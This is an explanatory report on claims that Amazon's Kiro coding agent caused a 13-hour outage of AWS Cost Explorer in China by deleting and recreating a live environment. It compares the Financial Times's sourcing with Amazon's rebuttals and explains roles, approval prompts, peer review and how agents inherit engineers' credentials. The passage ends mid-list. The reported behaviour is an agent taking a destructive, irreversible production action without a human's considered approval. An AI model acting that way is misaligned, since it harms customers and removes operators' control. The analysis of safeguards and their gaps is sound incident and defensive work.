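# Reports that Amazon's Kiro coding agent caused a December 2025 AWS outage

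## The service, the tools and the sequence of events

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 by choosing to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Amazon confirmed an interruption but blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool could have led to the same problem. Neither side denies that an AI tool was involved. They disagree mostly about how much of the interruption to attribute to the agent and how much to the people who gave it access.

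### AWS and its regions

AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business. Companies rent computing power, storage, databases and hundreds of other services from it instead of running their own machines, so many websites and apps depend on it. AWS generates about 60 per cent of Amazon's operating profit, according to the Financial Times. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported that AWS had revenue of $35.6 billion in the last quarter before the dispute.

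The machines sit in 39 regions around the world. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* defines a region as a physical location where the company clusters data centres. Each region has at least three separate groups of data centres, many kilometres apart, with independent power, cooling and security. Customers choose which region to run their software in, and the separation is meant to keep a fault in one place from spreading to the others.

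A partition is a group of regions with its own accounts and credentials. AWS's *Partitions* lists three: one for the ordinary commercial regions, one for the regions in China and one for US government work. Each partition runs its own copy of the access-control system, and credentials from one do not work in another, so partitions are much more isolated from each other than regions are.

The December interruption happened in mainland China, where AWS has two regions, Beijing and Ningxia. Local companies operate them, and customers need a separate Chinese account to use either, as AWS China explains to new users. The two regions share some infrastructure. When AWS China (2020) brought Cost Explorer to both, it placed the service's endpoints (the network addresses through which users and programs reach it) only in Ningxia.

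### What Cost Explorer does

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Cloud bills are hard to predict because the charge depends on how much of each service a customer uses, and a forgotten server can run up costs for weeks. According to AWS, the service provides graphs and reports covering up to the last 13 months, forecasts the next 18 months, and recommends which discounted long-term capacity to buy. Customers can use it through a web page for free, or query it from a program for a cent per request.

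Customers' applications do not run on Cost Explorer, so a shop that runs on AWS can still take orders when it goes down. Customers lose the ability to view their bill there. The figures are not live, since AWS says it refreshes them at least once every 24 hours, so someone who checks spending weekly might not notice a 13-hour outage. A company trying to find the source of a runaway cost would notice, as would one whose software retrieves the figures automatically.

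### Production, roles and approvals

Software teams usually keep more than one copy of a system. They try out changes in a test environment, where a mistake only wastes time. The production environment is the live set of servers, data stores and settings that serves customers. Engineers routinely delete and rebuild test environments, often because building a new one is quicker than repairing the old one. Doing the same in production leaves customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

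Two controls normally help prevent an engineer from causing that outcome. The first is the role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takon to act in AWS. One role might allow its holder to read a billing database, and another might allow its holder to delete it. The second is peer review, in which another person approves a change before it reaches production and can catch bad changes that the role would permit. Amazon attributes the December incident to a failure of the first control, which it describes as a "misconfigured role".

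### Tools that suggest and tools that act

The first AI tools for programmers mostly made suggestions. They read the file open in the editor and offered the next few lines, or answered questions in a chat window. A person had to accept the text and run it before anything else happened.

An AI coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes code and can also run commands and change systems. The program passes the user's task to the model, runs the command the model returns on a real machine, and passes the output back to the model, which then returns the next command. This loop continues until the model indicates that the task is done or somebody stops it. An agent may run a harmful command before anyone reads it, whereas a tool that only suggests code can't do damage unless a person accepts the suggestion.

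An agent can restore human review through an authorisation prompt, a request that the user approve an action before the agent carries it out. Having to approve every step makes an agent less useful, so many products let users turn the prompts off for some or all actions. An agent is also limited by the permissions of the role it acts under. With read-only permission, it may read the wrong data but cannot change or delete anything.

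### Kiro and Amazon Q Developer

AWS released Kiro as a preview on 14 July 2025, the date of SiliconANGLE's launch-day report, *AWS launches Kiro* (2025). It began as a code editor with built-in agents, and its selling point was that it worked from written specifications. *Introducing Kiro*, the launch post by Swaminathan and Singh, contrasts this with "vibe coding", which means repeatedly prompting a model until an application seems to work, with no record of the decisions made along the way.

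In one example, the developer of an online craft shop types one sentence asking for a customer review system. Kiro expands it into written requirements, including edge cases the developer may not have thought of, then produces a technical design with database structures and an ordered list of tasks. The developer starts the tasks one at a time and can inspect the changes after each. Kiro also has "hooks", which start an agent in the background when an event occurs, such as a file being saved.

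All this concerns writing software, not deleting a live environment, but Kiro soon became available outside the editor. In November 2025, AWS made it generally available and added a command-line version, according to Singh's *One year of Kiro*. Engineers do much of their server and infrastructure work at the command line, and Singh recommends that version for automating it. Neither the Financial Times's article nor Amazon's rebuttal identifies the version used in December or indicates whether the engineer had written a specification for the job.

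Employees connected a second incident with Amazon Q Developer, the company's earlier AI coding assistant. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support* lists its editor features as inline suggestions, chat and code generation. Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer*, a reference entry for programmers, also describes an agent that can plan and make changes across many files, so the Financial Times's description of it as a chatbot is slightly incomplete. Q Developer's command-line tool later became Kiro's. AWS is now retiring Q Developer in favour of Kiro, and AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* gives 30 April 2027 as the last day of support for the editor plugins.

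### Postmortems and Correction of Error

When a service fails, its engineers usually write a postmortem, an internal analysis of what broke, why, and what they will change. The Financial Times reported that Amazon posted one about the December interruption. Amazon calls its process for these documents Correction of Error, or COE. AWS's customer guide *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* distinguishes a COE from a postmortem, saying that a COE focuses on corrective action and a postmortem on documenting the failure. In ordinary usage, "postmortem" covers both.

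The process starts once service is restored. The team measures the impact, including how many customers were affected and how badly. It then builds a timeline, which should start with the first trigger rather than when someone noticed the problem, and should explain any gap longer than 10 or 15 minutes. The team then answers questions about how it detected the fault, diagnosed it and limited the damage.

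To find the cause, the team asks "why?" about five times, each time about the previous answer. In the guide's example, an action caused a problem because it contained a typing error. The error got through because nothing validated the command, and nothing validated it because the process did not require validation and the tool could not perform it. Each answer gets a remedy with a named owner and a due date. The guide rules out using the exercise to assign blame or punish anyone. If an answer is human error, the guide tells the team to ask why the error was possible.

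By that standard, "user error" is an early answer in the chain, and the analysis should continue past it. Amazon does seem to have gone further internally, since the safeguards it announced include mandatory peer review for production access, which addresses a missing check more than a careless person. But the document is not public. AWS publishes a separate kind of report, the Post-Event Summary, only when an issue has what it calls "broad and significant customer impact". A fault in one cost-reporting service in China would probably fall short of that, and the newest entry on the public list is for an outage two months earlier.

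### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | AWS launches Kiro as a preview |
| 19–20 October 2025 | An outage centred on Northern Virginia disrupts many AWS services for about 15 hours |
| November 2025 | Kiro becomes generally available, with a command-line version |
| Mid-December 2025 | Cost Explorer suffers a 13-hour interruption in mainland China; neither side has published the exact date |
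| 19–20 February 2026 | The Financial Times reports the interruption and Kiro's part in it |
| 20 February 2026 | Amazon publishes a rebuttal |
| 11 March 2026 | Amazon publishes a second rebuttal, about outages on its retail site |

The October outage was separate from the December one and had a different cause. It is the one people outside the industry may remember, because it knocked well-known services offline, including ChatGPT and the messaging app Signal. Amazon's own Prime streaming and music services also went down, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

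Its cause lay in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as amazon.com into the numeric address that computers use, like a phone book for the internet (CU Boulder, 2025). DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, has software that keeps its DNS entries up to date. One component plans where traffic should go, and three identical copies of a second component apply those plans.

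On the night of 19 October, one of those copies was running unusually slowly, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. A faster copy applied a newer plan and began clearing out old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its own outdated one, because it had checked that its plan was current only at the start. The clean-up process deleted the outdated plan because it was old, although it was now the live one. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to intervene manually.

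Engineers restored the DNS entries in under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual servers had already failed, and the resulting backlog disrupted the distribution of network traffic from 5:30 a.m. Pacific time. AWS puts the end of the event at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it started, although engineers were still repairing parts of Redshift, a data-analysis service, until shortly after 4 a.m. the next day.

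The two events are superficially alike because automated software at AWS deleted something live in October and, according to the Financial Times, did so again in December. But the October software followed fixed rules and failed because of a timing defect that its designers had missed. AWS's account of the October outage gives no role to Kiro or any other AI tool, and the Financial Times presented that outage as a separate and far more severe event.

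Amazon posted its rebuttal on the afternoon of Friday 20 February and said the newspaper's report had come out the day before. Some copies of the article are dated the 20th, perhaps only because of time zones and republication. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* cites a Reuters story of Thursday 19 February in which an Amazon spokesperson already blamed misconfigured access controls.

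The second rebuttal answered another Financial Times report, about failures on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said those failures did not involve AWS. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates this rebuttal to 11 March.

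## What the Financial Times reported and how Amazon answered

Almost everything publicly known about Kiro's part in the December interruption comes from one short Financial Times article that cited unnamed sources. Amazon replied in that article, then in a statement to other outlets, and then in a blog post, changing its wording slightly each time. The two accounts contradict each other less than the tone of Amazon's post suggests.

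### The sources behind each claim

The Financial Times attributed its central claim, the best sourced in its report, to four people familiar with the matter. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. They also said the tool had determined that its best option was to "delete and recreate the environment".

The newspaper put those last five words in quotation marks without attributing them. They could be a source's phrase, a line from Amazon's postmortem, or text Kiro printed while working. Coding agents often print a short plan before acting, so words copied from Kiro's output would be good evidence that the agent proposed the deletion. If an engineer was summarising afterwards, "determined" might loosely describe something less striking. For example, the engineer might have asked for a rebuild that Kiro carried out in the wrong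 environment.

The four sources also may not all have witnessed the incident, since journalists use "people familiar with the matter" for anyone from the engineer at the keyboard to a colleague who read about it later. Amazon had posted a postmortem internally, so all four may have learned about the 13 hours and the deletion from that document. If so, their agreement would add very little, though the document would still be decent evidence because Amazon's own engineers would have written it from the records.

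The newspaper reported that the postmortem existed and quoted a single word, "outage", in connection with it. It gave none of the findings and did not claim to have seen the document. A month later, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times article about Amazon's shopping site, described both a briefing note and an executive's email as "seen by the FT". The lack of any such phrase in February suggests that the reporters had heard about the postmortem but not read it, though newspapers sometimes don't disclose that they have seen a document, to protect the person who supplied it.

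Two further claims, about permissions and approval, are less well sourced. "Employees", whose number the Financial Times did not give, said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The newspaper also wrote that the engineers "did not require a second person's approval" in these cases, although they normally would. It did not attribute this claim, which presumably came from the same employees.

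It is also ambiguous. The engineers may have been allowed to make the change alone, which would be a gap in Amazon's controls, or they may have been supposed to ask a colleague and didn't, which would be much closer to what most people mean by "user error". Amazon later announced that it had made peer review mandatory for production access. This favours the first reading, since a company doesn't usually need to introduce a rule it already enforces.

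One senior AWS employee said that there had been at least two production outages in recent months, that they were "small but entirely foreseeable", and that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Nobody else in the article addresses whether a human was supervising Kiro at the time, so a fairly important part of the story depends on one person, who was describing two incidents at once and whose role in either is unknown.

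Several employees said an AI tool was at the centre of the earlier incident, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer. Amazon disputes where that incident happened.

### What the newspaper did not report

The Financial Times did not report what task the engineers had given Kiro, beyond the senior employee's phrase about resolving "an issue". This makes the agent's behaviour hard to judge. Deleting the environment was an extreme overreaction if Kiro had been asked to correct a label on a graph. If it had been asked to repair a deployment that had already half failed, a rebuild was still drastic, but a human engineer might also have considered it.

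The Financial Times also did not report the commands that Kiro ran. Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, later described the event as a teardown-and-replace in CloudFormation, AWS's tool for creating and removing infrastructure from a written template. This is plausible, since engineers use CloudFormation for that kind of work, but Quinn named no source.

It is also unknown whether anyone approved the commands. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so there are at least two possibilities. The engineer may have turned the prompts off, in which case nobody specifically approved the deletion, or may have accepted the prompt, perhaps after accepting dozens of harmless ones. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" fits the first possibility better. Amazon has not said which is right, though it would know from its records.

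The newspaper did not explain how engineers restored the service. Thirteen hours could mean that a rebuild took all night, that staff had to recover lost data from backups, or that hours went by before anyone noticed, and these would be quite different failures. The article also omits the exact date and the number of customers affected. It describes the service without naming it, and Amazon identified it as Cost Explorer.

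The gaps in the article don't discredit the reporting. Few people inside Amazon would know the exact commands, so a source who repeated them to a journalist would be easy to identify. The article gives reasonable grounds for thinking that Kiro deleted something it should not have, but the gaps leave much weaker grounds for any view about why.

### The 80 per cent target

Some employees told the Financial Times they still doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, given the risk of error. They added that Amazon had set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding tasks at least once a week, and that it was tracking adoption closely. The article includes no denial from Amazon on this point. The company said it wanted customers and employees to benefit from efficiency gains.

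Later reporting supports the figure. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily to pump up internal usage* summarises a second Financial Times investigation, from May 2026, which described a target of more than 80 per cent of developers using AI each week and internal leaderboards of AI consumption. Some employees said they had used MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform, to raise their own numbers.

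The target employees described covered AI tools in general. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* gave the impression that it was a target for Kiro, which goes further than the original article. The mistake is understandable, because Amazon was steering its staff towards Kiro at the time. About three weeks before the interruption, Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described an internal memo in which the company said it did not plan to support more third-party AI development tools.

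Some developers resented this. According to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*, they were frustrated by limits on using Claude Code, a rival coding agent made by Anthropic that AWS promotes to customers. One asked in a written comment why customers should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for internal use. Amazon has since opened access to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while saying that 83 per cent of its engineers use Kiro.

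So the people talking to reporters may well have had a grievance about AI tools before December. The target also bears on Amazon's claim that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". If most developers use an AI tool every week, one will be in use during a large share of incidents, so its presence is weak evidence that it caused one. But this supports Amazon's claim only if Kiro was merely present, and the four sources said Kiro made the change that took the service down.

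No source has said that the engineer used Kiro for this job because of the pressure to meet the target.

### What Amazon told the newspaper

Amazon first responded in the Financial Times article. The company said that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action", and that both incidents were "user error, not AI error". It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It published no data on this, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had compared error rates.

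Amazon said that the engineer involved in the December incident had "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". This is the closest the company has come to answering the claim that Kiro chose the deletion, but it is ambiguous. Amazon may mean that Kiro only did what the engineer told it to do, or that Kiro did choose the deletion but could do harm only because the engineer's permissions were too broad. On the second reading, Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree only about which part of the events to call the cause.

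"User error" is also ambiguous. The error Amazon describes is a permission setting, and in many large companies administrators or a separate team set engineers' permissions. If that was true here, the person who made the mistake may never have used Kiro, though most people would take the "user" to be the engineer who was running it. Amazon has not said who configured the role or who had expected the permissions to be narrower.

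GeekWire correctly pointed out that this core defence was already in the original Financial Times story, and that Amazon's later blog post mostly restated it more prominently. People often miss this. A month later, for instance, Fortune (2026) described "user error" as something Amazon had "since said", as if the company had come up with the explanation after publication.

### The statement to other outlets

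AWS then sent a statement to news organisations that were covering the story. Reuters received a version by email, and CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes most of the same sentences. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* includes the full text, which was added after AWS contacted the site.

This version gives more detail about the extent of the event. AWS named Cost Explorer as the affected service, placed the interruption in "one of our two Regions in Mainland China", and said that computing, storage, databases and AI services had kept working. It called the event "brief" but gave no duration. It also said that it had added safeguards "following these events", although the statement describes only one event. Amazon had used the singular, "following the December incident", in its response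 to the Financial Times. The plural may be a slip, or the writer may have had both reported incidents in mind.

AWS also defended Kiro, saying that it "puts developers in control" because users have to configure which actions it can take and because it requests authorisation by default. CRN concluded from this that "AI did not bypass human engineers", but that doesn't follow, because users can change the default. We would need to know how the engineer had configured Kiro to tell whether it requested authorisation in December.

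### The blog post of 20 February

On Friday afternoon Amazon published "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". Kiro appears in the title but not in the body. The post omits the earlier remark about coincidence and the point about authorisation by default. It also refers to a "misconfigured role" instead of an engineer with "broader permissions than expected".

The description of the location also changed, from one of two regions in mainland China to "one of our 39 Geographic Regions around the world" in the post. Both descriptions can be true, but the second makes the event sound far smaller and leaves out the country. Quinn objected to the second description, arguing that the fault took out Cost Explorer throughout AWS's mainland China partition.

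In the post, Amazon added that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had told the newspaper only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In the final paragraph of its post, Amazon said that its Correction of Error process lets it learn from any incident "(just like this one)". The bracketed words are missing from the copy Engadget reprinted the next day. Amazon may have edited the post after publishing it, or Engadget may have worked from an emailed version. By including those words, Amazon comes close to confirming that the December event went through its internal review, as the Financial Times had reported.

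### Comparing the two accounts

| Claim in the Financial Times | Amazon's public response |
|---|---|
| An AI tool was involved | Accepts this, and calls it a coincidence |
| Errors involving AI tools led to the interruption | Denies it, and blames misconfigured access controls |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | Calls it "brief" and gives no figure |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Does not address the deletion; says "not an AI autonomy issue" |
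| AI tools had their operator's permissions | Says this engineer's permissions were broader than expected |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | Does not address this, but has since made peer review mandatory |
| Engineers let the agent work without intervention | Says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Amazon wrote an internal postmortem | Says it reviews incidents like this one |
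| AWS suffered a second such outage | Calls this "entirely false" |

Only two rows contain a direct contradiction. In one, the parties disagree about a fact of the second incident that Amazon's records could settle. In the other, they disagree about the cause, though the disagreement is partly about wording. Amazon wrote that the interruption resulted from user error, "not AI as the story claims". But the newspaper's opening sentence attributes the outages to "errors involving its own AI tools", which could include a person's error in giving a tool too many permissions. The reporters also included the excessive permissions and the missing approval in their own account.

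An outage can have more than one cause. If an agent decides to delete a live environment and a badly configured role lets it, the outage depends on both the decision and the role. Amazon names the role as the cause, presumably because its engineers could fix that most directly. The Financial Times gave more prominence to the decision because that was the new and alarming part. Both can be right about the events. To support "not AI" in a stronger sense, Amazon would need evidence that Kiro did nothing unreasonable with the access it had, and Amazon has offered none.

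The safeguards support the newspaper's account, though less than some commentators thought. The Decoder remarked that introducing peer review only after the incidents "sits uneasily" with the claim that they were simply user error. Amazon can fairly say that peer review catches careless humans as well as careless agents, so it admitted nothing about AI by adopting it. It did, however, admit in effect that one person could change that production system without a second check, as employees had told the newspaper.

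### Amazon's silence on the deletion

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that a Kiro agent had deleted a production environment. Amazon's replies to the Financial Times and the statement AWS sent to other outlets did not confirm or deny it either.

Amazon's post didn't deny the deletion, which may be significant because Amazon published it specifically to correct the newspaper, and the deletion was the most damaging detail in the story. If Kiro had deleted nothing, Amazon could have refuted the report in one sentence. Politeness doesn't explain the omission, since Amazon was willing to use words like "entirely false" about the second incident. It also had time to check, because the postmortem was already written and the reporters had asked for comment before they published.

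Amazon's silence about the reported deletion could have an innocent explanation. Companies often avoid discussing technical details in public because each one leads to more questions. Or the report might be broadly right but wrong on a detail. Perhaps Kiro removed only part of the environment, and a denial would have forced Amazon to explain what had happened. Still, the silence is decent evidence that something close to the reported deletion took place. It is weaker evidence that Kiro came up with the idea unprompted, because a company could easily decide that point was too complicated to dispute in a short post.

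Similar reasoning applies to the reported 13 hours. Amazon knew the exact duration but used the word "brief" instead of giving it. If it had been, say, 40 minutes, publishing that figure would have been an obvious way to embarrass the newspaper.

### How far to trust each side

The anonymous insiders had possible motives to exaggerate. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, a few weeks before the article, and the arguments over AI targets and permitted tools had already begun. But a grievance is more likely to affect someone's opinions than to make four people invent the same facts. It is a good reason to discount "entirely foreseeable", one employee's judgement in hindsight, but a poor reason to discount the reported duration of the outage.

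They have also been fairly accurate on the points Amazon has addressed. The company confirmed that there was an interruption in December, that an AI tool was involved and that permissions were too broad. However, Amazon says the sources, or the reporters, placed the second incident in the wrong part of the company. That should slightly lower confidence in the article's precision on other details, such as who needed whose approval.

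Amazon has the command logs, the role's settings and the postmortem, so it is much better placed than any outsider to know what happened. But it also sells Kiro, which GeekWire noted makes any story about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. A listed company takes a real risk if it publishes a plain falsehood about its products, so Amazon's specific factual statements deserve some weight, including its claim that no customer inquired. It risks far less by choosing which facts to publish. "User error" and "coincidence" are judgments about what to blame rather than factual statements, and readers can't test them without seeing the records.

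The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and so is the spokesperson who gave Amazon's statements. *Incident 1442* (2026), the AI Incident Database's public entry on the event, credits the blog post to "Amazon Staff". No named engineer or executive has vouched for either version.

Some observers treated the force of Amazon's reaction as evidence. New York Times reporter Mike Isaac called it "the most prickly" response from the company in years, according to GeekWire. Quinn could not recall AWS ever publishing a post to demand that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption, and argued that the company was protecting its AI tools to the detriment of its engineers. Quinn seems right about Amazon's priorities, but the reaction does little to show what Kiro did, because a company with a lot of money at stake in AI agents would probably react angrily whether the story was true or false.

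### Developments since February

In March, after Amazon's rebuttal, the Financial Times repeated its account in its article about the shopping site. It again wrote that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that the tool "opted to" delete and recreate the environment, and that AWS had suffered at least two incidents linked to AI coding assistants. It included Amazon's original, milder answer about the second incident but left out "entirely false". The repetition suggests that the editors still trusted their sources, but the article contains no new evidence about December.

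Amazon's next post, on 11 March, has nearly the same title as the February one. In it, Amazon wrote that the Financial Times had "corrected some of its initial assertions", referring to the March report about the shopping site. Amazon did not mention the December interruption in that post or claim that the newspaper had changed anything in the February article.

As of early December 2026, the Financial Times does not appear to have corrected or retracted its February article, or to have defended it beyond repeating the account. No AWS executive appears to have said publicly what Kiro was asked to do or what it did. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted that Amazon had never shared the internal report with the public, and no copy seems to have appeared since.

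## How the agent came to hold an engineer's permissions

Amazon said an engineer's role was too broad, and the employees said AI tools had their users' permissions. These accounts are consistent, because a coding agent on an engineer's computer normally has the engineer's access. But they don't explain why nobody stopped the deletion, which depends on other controls.

### From the engineer's role to the agent's command

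An engineer who wants to work on a live AWS system first takes on a role. AWS checks that the engineer is allowed to use it and issues temporary credentials: an access key, a secret key and a session token. The credentials expire after a set time, which is an hour in sample code AWS published on its security blog in April 2026. The engineer's computer keeps them in a settings file or in the current session, so each new command can use them without another login.

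Kiro runs on the same computer and takes its credentials from there, as AWS explains in the same post. When the language model returns a command, Kiro runs it. AWS's command-line program then attaches the engineer's credentials and sends the request, which looks the same as if the engineer had typed the command.

According to *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS then authenticates whoever made the request and examines its details to decide whether to allow it. It refuses unless a policy explicitly allows the action, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. AWS gives these rules in its documentation for the China regions, where the December interruption took place.

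AWS does not check at any step whether a person or a program issued the command. If a developer has permission to delete stored files and runs an agent with the same credentials, the agent can delete them too. AWS's policies cannot restrict the agent without also restricting the developer, unless something marks the requests as the agent's.

Such a marker now exists, but it covers only some requests. AWS described it in March 2026 as a recent addition. It depends on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. When an agent sends a request through an MCP server that AWS runs, the server adds a label, and customers can write a policy that refuses any deletion with that label. But Kiro can also run ordinary shell commands, which go straight to AWS without the label. AWS acknowledged in April that the policy would allow the same deletion if it came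 from the shell.

The interruption was in China. If the barrier between AWS's partitions also applies to Amazon's own engineers, Kiro's session must have included credentials for China, because credentials for only Virginia, say, would not have worked there. Kiro could still have picked the wrong set, since an engineer's computer may hold several.

Unless an engineer isolates Kiro, it can reach anything for which the engineer has credentials. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* (March 2026), a practitioner's guide, describes the several steps this isolation takes. The setup uses a separate settings file that lists only read-only access, an empty credentials file so that Kiro cannot fall back on anything else, and a shortcut that always starts Kiro with both files. The engineer then has Kiro list the accounts it can see. If one called "prod-admin" appears, the isolation has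 failed.

This describes Kiro as AWS sells it. Amazon may give its own staff other ways to obtain credentials, and it has not published the settings of the role involved in December. But the employees described AI tools as an extension of the operator, which matches how Kiro works for customers, so their description doesn't imply that Amazon had given the agent special privileges.

### The same delete request under two roles

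Nobody has published the commands Kiro ran, so this example is invented. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failed update to a stack called "cost-reports-prod". A stack is a group of resources that AWS's CloudFormation tool manages together, in this case a database, some servers and their network settings. The agent concludes that rebuilding the stack would be quickest and sends a request to delete it.

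In one version, the engineer's role allows every action on the stack and on the resources in it. AWS authenticates the session and finds a policy that allows the request and none that denies it. CloudFormation starts deleting the resources, and customers lose the service until somebody rebuilds it.

In the other version, the role has the same permissions plus one statement that denies deletion of anything whose name ends in "-prod". AWS therefore refuses the request, the agent receives an "access denied" error, and the service keeps running. AWS would also have refused the command if the engineer had typed it.

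The denial has to cover more than one command, because an agent that gets an error will often try another method. If the role blocks only the command that deletes a whole stack, the agent might delete the database directly, or remove it by updating the stack from a template that no longer includes it. A denial that covers the individual resources blocks most of these methods. In its April post, AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to ask how much damage it could do rather than which permissions the task needs.

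AWS also recommends setting a permission boundary, which it says keeps an agent's role within its intended limits even if someone misconfigures the role. The boundary is a separate policy that caps what the role can grant, so the role's holder gets only the permissions that appear in both. If the role allows reading, writing and deleting but the boundary allows only reading and writing, the holder cannot delete. A security team can attach a boundary without relying on developers to choose the right role. Amazon says this kind of misconfiguration caused the December interruption, but it has not said whether the role involved had a boundary. If it did, the boundary must also have been too loose.

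Engineers often have broad roles because they may need to delete things in an emergency. If an agent shares an engineer's role, any limit on the agent also limits the engineer. AWS therefore suggests separate, narrower roles for agents. These roles only help if developers use them, and AWS writes that without further controls, developers often give agents their own administrator credentials or even production roles.

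### Approval by the user and approval by a colleague

A role limits which requests AWS will accept, whereas authorisation prompts and peer review depend on a person noticing a bad idea. Coverage of the incident has often confused the prompts with peer review. Gizmodo, for instance, wrote that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Kiro's documentation describes no such requirement. The person using the agent answers its prompts alone. The second person's approval described by the Financial Times seems to have been part of Amazon's engineering process, not a feature of Kiro.

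| | Authorisation prompt | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The engineer using Kiro | Another person |
| When | Just before Kiro acts | Before a change reaches production |
| What they see | Usually one command or file edit | Ideally the whole change and the reason for it |
| Who can turn it off | In the 2025 documentation, the user | Whoever sets the team's rules |

An engineer answering an agent's prompts wants the task finished, which is a disadvantage in a reviewer. If the engineer has misunderstood which system is live, the prompt won't necessarily correct the mistake. A colleague starts without that motive or misunderstanding but may take an hour to respond, so teams are tempted to skip peer review when something has already broken.

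TechTarget reported on a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. It found that 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource benefits from making unchecked code look like a problem, and the survey covered code rather than commands on a live system. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that distrust of AI doesn't reliably make people check its work.

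### Kiro's prompts in late 2025

AWS updated several pages of Kiro's documentation within a few weeks of the interruption, so they give a fairly good picture of the product at the time. The most useful page, *Built-in tools*, is dated 2 December 2025 and covers the command-line version. By default, Kiro could read files without asking, but it needed the user's approval to edit a file, run a shell command or use its "aws" tool, which sends requests to AWS. With those defaults, Kiro would have had to show its user a deletion command before running it.

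Users had many ways to remove the prompts. They could list shell commands that Kiro could run without asking, let it run all read-only commands, or approve a whole tool in a custom agent's settings.

Users could approve the "aws" tool's access to a whole AWS service in advance. AWS's *Built-in Tools*, the equivalent page for Amazon Q Developer's command-line tool, describes this setting as a list of services the agent can access without a prompt. An engineer who wanted Kiro to check the state of a CloudFormation stack might have added CloudFormation to the list. On a plain reading, Kiro could then also have deleted the stack without asking, because the setting did not distinguish harmless requests from destructive ones.

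Users could also switch off prompts while working. When Kiro asked to use a tool, the user could allow it once, refuse, or trust the tool for the rest of the session, according to Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*, which AWS updated on 8 January 2026. An engineer who chose to trust the shell tool while Kiro was listing files would have seen no prompt for a deletion later in that session. The page advises users to keep prompts on for the "aws" tool when they work with production resources.

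The command `/tools trust-all` removed every prompt. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, updated on 18 November 2025, AWS warned users not to run the command in production environments. For example, Kiro might respond to a request to "optimize" some servers by shutting down ones that were in use. For use elsewhere, AWS recommended backups, close monitoring and credentials with minimal permissions. It also told users that they were responsible for everything Kiro did. The warning about production was still there when AWS updated the document in June 2026.

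The code editor, by contrast, defaulted to Autopilot mode, in which Kiro could edit files and run commands "without asking for approval at each step", according to Kiro's *Autopilot* page, which AWS updated on 18 December 2025. In the alternative, Supervised mode, Kiro paused after each turn that included file edits.

That seems to contradict Amazon's claim that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. AWS's *Privacy and security* documentation for Kiro, from August 2026, mostly resolves this. It says that shell commands have a separate approval process and that, in both modes, Kiro asks before running any command the user has not already trusted. If the editor worked that way in December 2025, Amazon's claim was roughly right about commands that could delete an environment. It was wrong about file edits in Autopilot, and "any action" was also too broad for the command-line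 version, which could read files without asking.

The editor's list of trusted commands also had a weakness, at least by mid-2026, because Kiro compared only the beginning of a command with the list, as Kiro's *Terminal integration* explains. If a user trusted everything beginning with "npm", a common tool for installing software, Kiro would also run any unrelated command joined to the end of an npm command. Users could keep a separate list of phrases that forced a prompt for approval, but they had to think of the dangerous phrases in advance.

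### What a broad role leaves unexplained

Before Kiro sends a request to AWS, it determines whether to ask the user for approval. AWS checks the role only when the request arrives, so a broad role cannot turn off the approval prompt. The table shows what would happen in each case if Kiro proposed deleting an environment.

| | The role allows deletion | The role denies deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro asks and the user approves | AWS carries out the deletion | AWS refuses it |
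| Kiro asks and the user says no | Kiro sends no request | Kiro sends no request |
| Kiro does not ask | AWS carries out the deletion | AWS refuses it |

If the reported deletion happened, the role must have allowed it, as Amazon's account implies. That would be true whether the engineer approved a prompt or Kiro never showed one. The engineer's excessive permissions can't have been the reason the prompts failed. Readers could easily conclude otherwise from Amazon's fullest statement, which The Stack printed, because it moves directly from Kiro's default prompts to those permissions.

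It isn't even certain that the prompt was missing. The main evidence is the senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention", which could loosely describe someone who approved everything without reading it. There are at least four possibilities, and nobody has confirmed any of them:

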